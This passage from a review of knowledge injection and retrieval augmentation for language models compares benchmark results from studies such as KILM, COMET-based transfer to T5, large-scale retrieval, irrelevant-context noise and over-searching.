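| MNLI | 85.7 / 85.8 | 85.7 / 85.6 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 89.5 / 89.8 |
| SST-2 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| STS-B | 89.9 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| RTE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
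| MRPC | 86.4 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| CoLA | 51.3 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 58.7 |
| Mean | 83.3 | 83.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

CoLA and MRPC account for all of the smaller model's gain, and RTE accounts for over 90% of the larger model's. In the larger model, KILM is significantly ahead on RTE and QQP and significantly behind on STS-B and one of the MNLI scores. The other differences, including all of those in the smaller model, are not statistically significant.

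Xu, Namazifar and colleagues also trained a control model on the same descriptions, written as ordinary sentences ("X is ..."), for the same number of steps. They did not report its GLUE scores, so the small gains could come from the extra training.

One factual test asks which of several entities a name refers to, and the model chooses the entity whose description it assigns the highest probability. KILM scored 75.3, compared with 42.7 for BART-base and 30.9 for the control. This task is almost the same as KILM's training objective. When the models answered factual questions from memory, with a few examples in the prompt, the control did about as well as KILM. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, KILM raised BART-base's score from 2.2% to only 7.0%.

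Further training also lowered performance on a task outside GLUE, summarizing news articles. BART-large's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with human summaries, fell from 44.14 to 43.15 after KILM. The drop is statistically significant, although Xu, Namazifar and colleagues conclude that KILM preserves BART's general abilities.

### Everyday inferences in T5

Zhou, Le Bras and Choi (2023), in *Commonsense Knowledge Transfer for Pre-trained Language Models*, used a second model as their source of knowledge. The source model, COMET, learned from a graph of everyday events and their causes, effects and intentions. Given "he wants to cook a meal" and the relation "need", it writes "to buy ingredients". Zhou and colleagues had it write such inferences for 10 million sentences from Wikipedia and books, and then trained T5-base, an encoder-decoder model with 220 million parameters, on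 two tasks:

- T5 fills gaps in the sentence, the inference or the relation between them.
- T5 picks the right inference from four. One wrong option fits the same sentence under another relation, such as "to eat food", and two come from other sentences.

The GLUE scores barely changed:

| Task | T5-base | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 90.6 |
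| QNLI | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| QQP | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| RTE | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| STS-B | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Mean | 83.5 | 83.9 |

More than half of the 0.3-point gain comes from CoLA. On six commonsense tests, the average gain was 2.9 points. For these tests, Zhou and colleagues included controls trained for the same number of steps. The table shows results for three of the tests and the mean of all six, from three seeds.

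| Further training of T5-base | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | COPA | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary gap-filling on the same text | 62.1 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| Gap-filling on the graph's bare triples | 60.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 62.3 |
| Same method, inferences written by GPT-2 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 64.2 |
| Same method, inferences written by COMET | 64.1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 67.2 |

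Neither extra training alone nor the method without COMET's inferences explains much of the gain. GPT-2 had not learned from the graph, so its inferences were probably worse in form as well as content, but these comparisons are still stronger evidence that the knowledge helps than most encoder studies offer. The bare triples hurt T5 on all six tests, as they hurt BERT in the BERT_CS experiments. COPA is also part of SuperGLUE, so injected knowledge can improve scores on the tasks in a general benchmark that need it.

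It is hard to find recent controlled studies that train a generative model on encyclopedic or synthetic documents and report both factual and general scores. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports a result that shows the risk of narrow training, though not with knowledge documents. It describes training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, only to output the four-digit codes of relevant documents. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 40.2 to 33.6, where guessing gives 25. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, it fell from 47.3 to 38.3. The training data contained no general text, which likely explains both these losses and those of KEPLER's descriptions-only version.

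### Retrieved passages on reasoning tests

Retrieval studies seldom use GLUE, so the closest evidence comes from exam and reasoning tests. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, books, textbooks, mathematics and scientific papers, and split it into 1.9 billion passages. An encoder turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the program selects the passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with the question's. It first searches an approximate index, then reranks the best candidates with a stronger encoder.

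They gave ten passages to two versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the table, the MMLU and GPQA scores are unweighted averages over their subject groups.

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with passages | Errors removed | 70B alone | 70B with passages | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 76.2 | 21% | 82.4 | 85.0 | 15% |
| MMLU Pro, harder and with ten options | 39.8 | 53.1 | 22% | 57.8 | 65.4 | 18% |
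| AGI Eval, exams such as the LSAT | 56.2 | 58.9 | 6% | 71.1 | 72.2 | 4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 46.9 | 55.9 | 17% | 72.3 | 77.0 | 17% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 33.3 | 35.3 | 3% | 64.4 | 60.2 | −12% |

MMLU and MMLU Pro include questions about law, medicine and history, so gains there are unsurprising. AGI Eval is closer to GLUE because many of its questions include the text to reason about, and both models gain little on it.

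The gain on MATH is the best evidence that retrieval can help even when a problem already contains all the facts needed to solve it. An ideal reader needs nothing beyond the problem itself, so the entropy formula would allow no gain, but a real model may not find the method by itself, and a passage with a theorem or a similar worked problem could supply it. In an earlier comparison with three passages, mathematical texts alone raised the 8B model's MATH score from 46.9 to 52.7, while no other single source raised it above 48.4.

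Some of the gain may come from copies of test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph if it shared more than 70% of its 13-word sequences with a test question. For results from Google Search, they removed any paragraph that shared even one 13-word sequence, which cut the gain on MMLU Pro from 6.6 points to 3.0. The 70% rule may have left reworded questions and their solutions in the collection.

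The gain also depends on the choice of documents. The Wikipedia collection that most retrieval studies use raised the 8B model's average over all tests by only 0.7 points, while the full collection raised it by 6.8.

### Passages that have nothing to do with the question

A search program returns something even when a question needs no outside information. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by adding a random, irrelevant document to problems that models can solve without one. It tests seven models that reason at length before answering, and the table shows four of them and the mean of all seven. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BBEH-Mini is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The GPQA items are a selected subset.

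| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | BBEH-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 → 81.3 | 84.4 → 72.0 | 70.2 → 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 → 86.7 | 78.2 → 75.3 | 53.0 → 43.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.0 → 46.2 | 71.0 → 51.6 | 34.3 → 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7 → 60.0 | 66.7 → 39.9 | 33.5 → 25.0 |
| Mean of seven models | 72.8 → 62.6 | 70.1 → 57.7 | 45.0 → 39.6 |

Scores fell in all 21 comparisons. The drops on AIME are imprecise, since a year's competition has only 30 problems and a six-point drop is about two of them. But the GPQA set used here has 198 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 25 fewer correctly.

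The paper's headline losses of up to 80% are based on the harmonic mean of 11 test scores, which a single score near zero can pull down. For one small model, random documents reduced the harmonic mean by 64%, largely because one score fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The model's ordinary average score fell by 25%, from 48.5 to 36.2.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open models. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model assigns every possible next token a raw score. Putting "Computers are useful" before this prompt lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to about a third (e⁻¹·¹ ≈ 0.33). A sentence that states the answer raised the score by 4.8.

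Part of the loss comes from a small group of attention heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads attend less to the question and contribute less to the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful passages. K-BERT's mask similarly limits which tokens can attend to the inserted facts.

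Relevant passages can also hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B and a Mistral model solved fewer problems as the prompt grew, even when they could still find the evidence in it. Much of the drop appeared within 7,000 tokens.

Small models have particular trouble using retrieved text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and sorted questions by whether each model could answer them alone. On questions they could not answer alone, models below 7 billion parameters still failed 85–100% of the time when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding passages of any kind also made 42–100% of previously correct answers wrong. This range somewhat overstates the harm, because any change to the prompt could alter an answer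 that was right by luck.

### Models that decide when to search

If unnecessary passages do harm, a model should search only when it lacks the facts. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. The right response is to point this out or decline to answer. Nine models answered the questions with and without the option of searching Wikipedia up to ten times.

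| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on answerable questions | 55.5 | 68.8 |
| Correct on unanswerable questions | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

The cost counts each generated token as 1, each token read as 0.25 and each search as 500. The 53.6 figure is the average of the nine models' scores, but Xie and colleagues report 54.7. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for over 60% of the fall on unanswerable questions, dropping from 60.8 to 27.5. Without it, the average loss is 2.5 points instead of 5.9, so the doubled cost is a more general result than the fall on unanswerable questions.

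Models also have trouble choosing where to search. In *RAG in the Wild*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) asked three Qwen3 models to pick the best of several collections for each question. Searching the chosen collection did not consistently give higher scores than searching all of them, and sometimes gave lower scores than not searching at all.

Tools can also hurt performance. Lee and colleagues found that adding a search tool and a calculator improved results on clean prompts, but when the prompt contained irrelevant text, the model did worse with the tools than without them.

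### Larger models and rarer facts

A larger model has usually learned more of the facts in its training text, so retrieval should help less with common knowledge but remain useful for rare, recent or private facts. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues tested seven models with retrieval from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. The MMLU figures below are averages over its four subject groups. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and its column shows the score with retrieved passages divided by the score without them.

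| Model | MMLU alone | Change with passages | SimpleQA multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.5 | +7.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | +8.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | +2.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | +2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | −0.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

On MMLU, the gain from external knowledge disappears in the strongest models, but on SimpleQA even GPT-4o improves by about a third. Llama-3.1-8B's score rises to 34 times its baseline, mostly because that baseline is close to zero.

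Newer models show the same pattern on specialist questions. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the score of Google's small Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5 on 250 questions about fusion research, but gave the much larger GPT-5.4 little benefit. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval greatly improved GPT-4.1 nano's classification of risk, while larger models barely changed and some no longer gave judgements that had been correct.

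A larger model does no better on facts it has never learned. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests models on questions about Aventuria, a fictional world that stands in for private information. Without retrieved passages, a smaller and a larger model both scored near the minimum and were statistically tied. The larger one gave wrong answers that used real Aventurian names. Every version with retrieval did far better.

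The results of Lyu and colleagues are the main evidence that the benefit of retrieval does not simply decline as models get larger. Retrieved passages raised the scores of their 70B model by fewer points than those of their 8B model, but removed the same share of errors on MATH and nearly the same share on MMLU Pro. Both teams also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where its average over the four subject groups rose by 2.5 points in one study and about 5.5 in the other. GPT-4o's lack of improvement may therefore depend partly on the documents, the search method and the prompts.

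Baselines also differ between studies. Without passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.5 on MMLU in Xu, Zhuang and colleagues' study and 70.0 in Lyu and colleagues' study. Even with retrieval, it scored only 61.7 in the first study. Part of the large gain for small models could therefore come from a prompt that suited them badly.

The smallest models may not gain the most from retrieval. In *SePer* (2025), medium-sized models benefited most on question answering, probably because they lacked many facts but could still use a retrieved passage. This fits Pandey's finding that small models often fail to use a passage containing the answer. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) concludes that retrieval and model size complement each other, since small models with good passages came close to larger ones on questions that needed citations but trailed them on complex reasoning.
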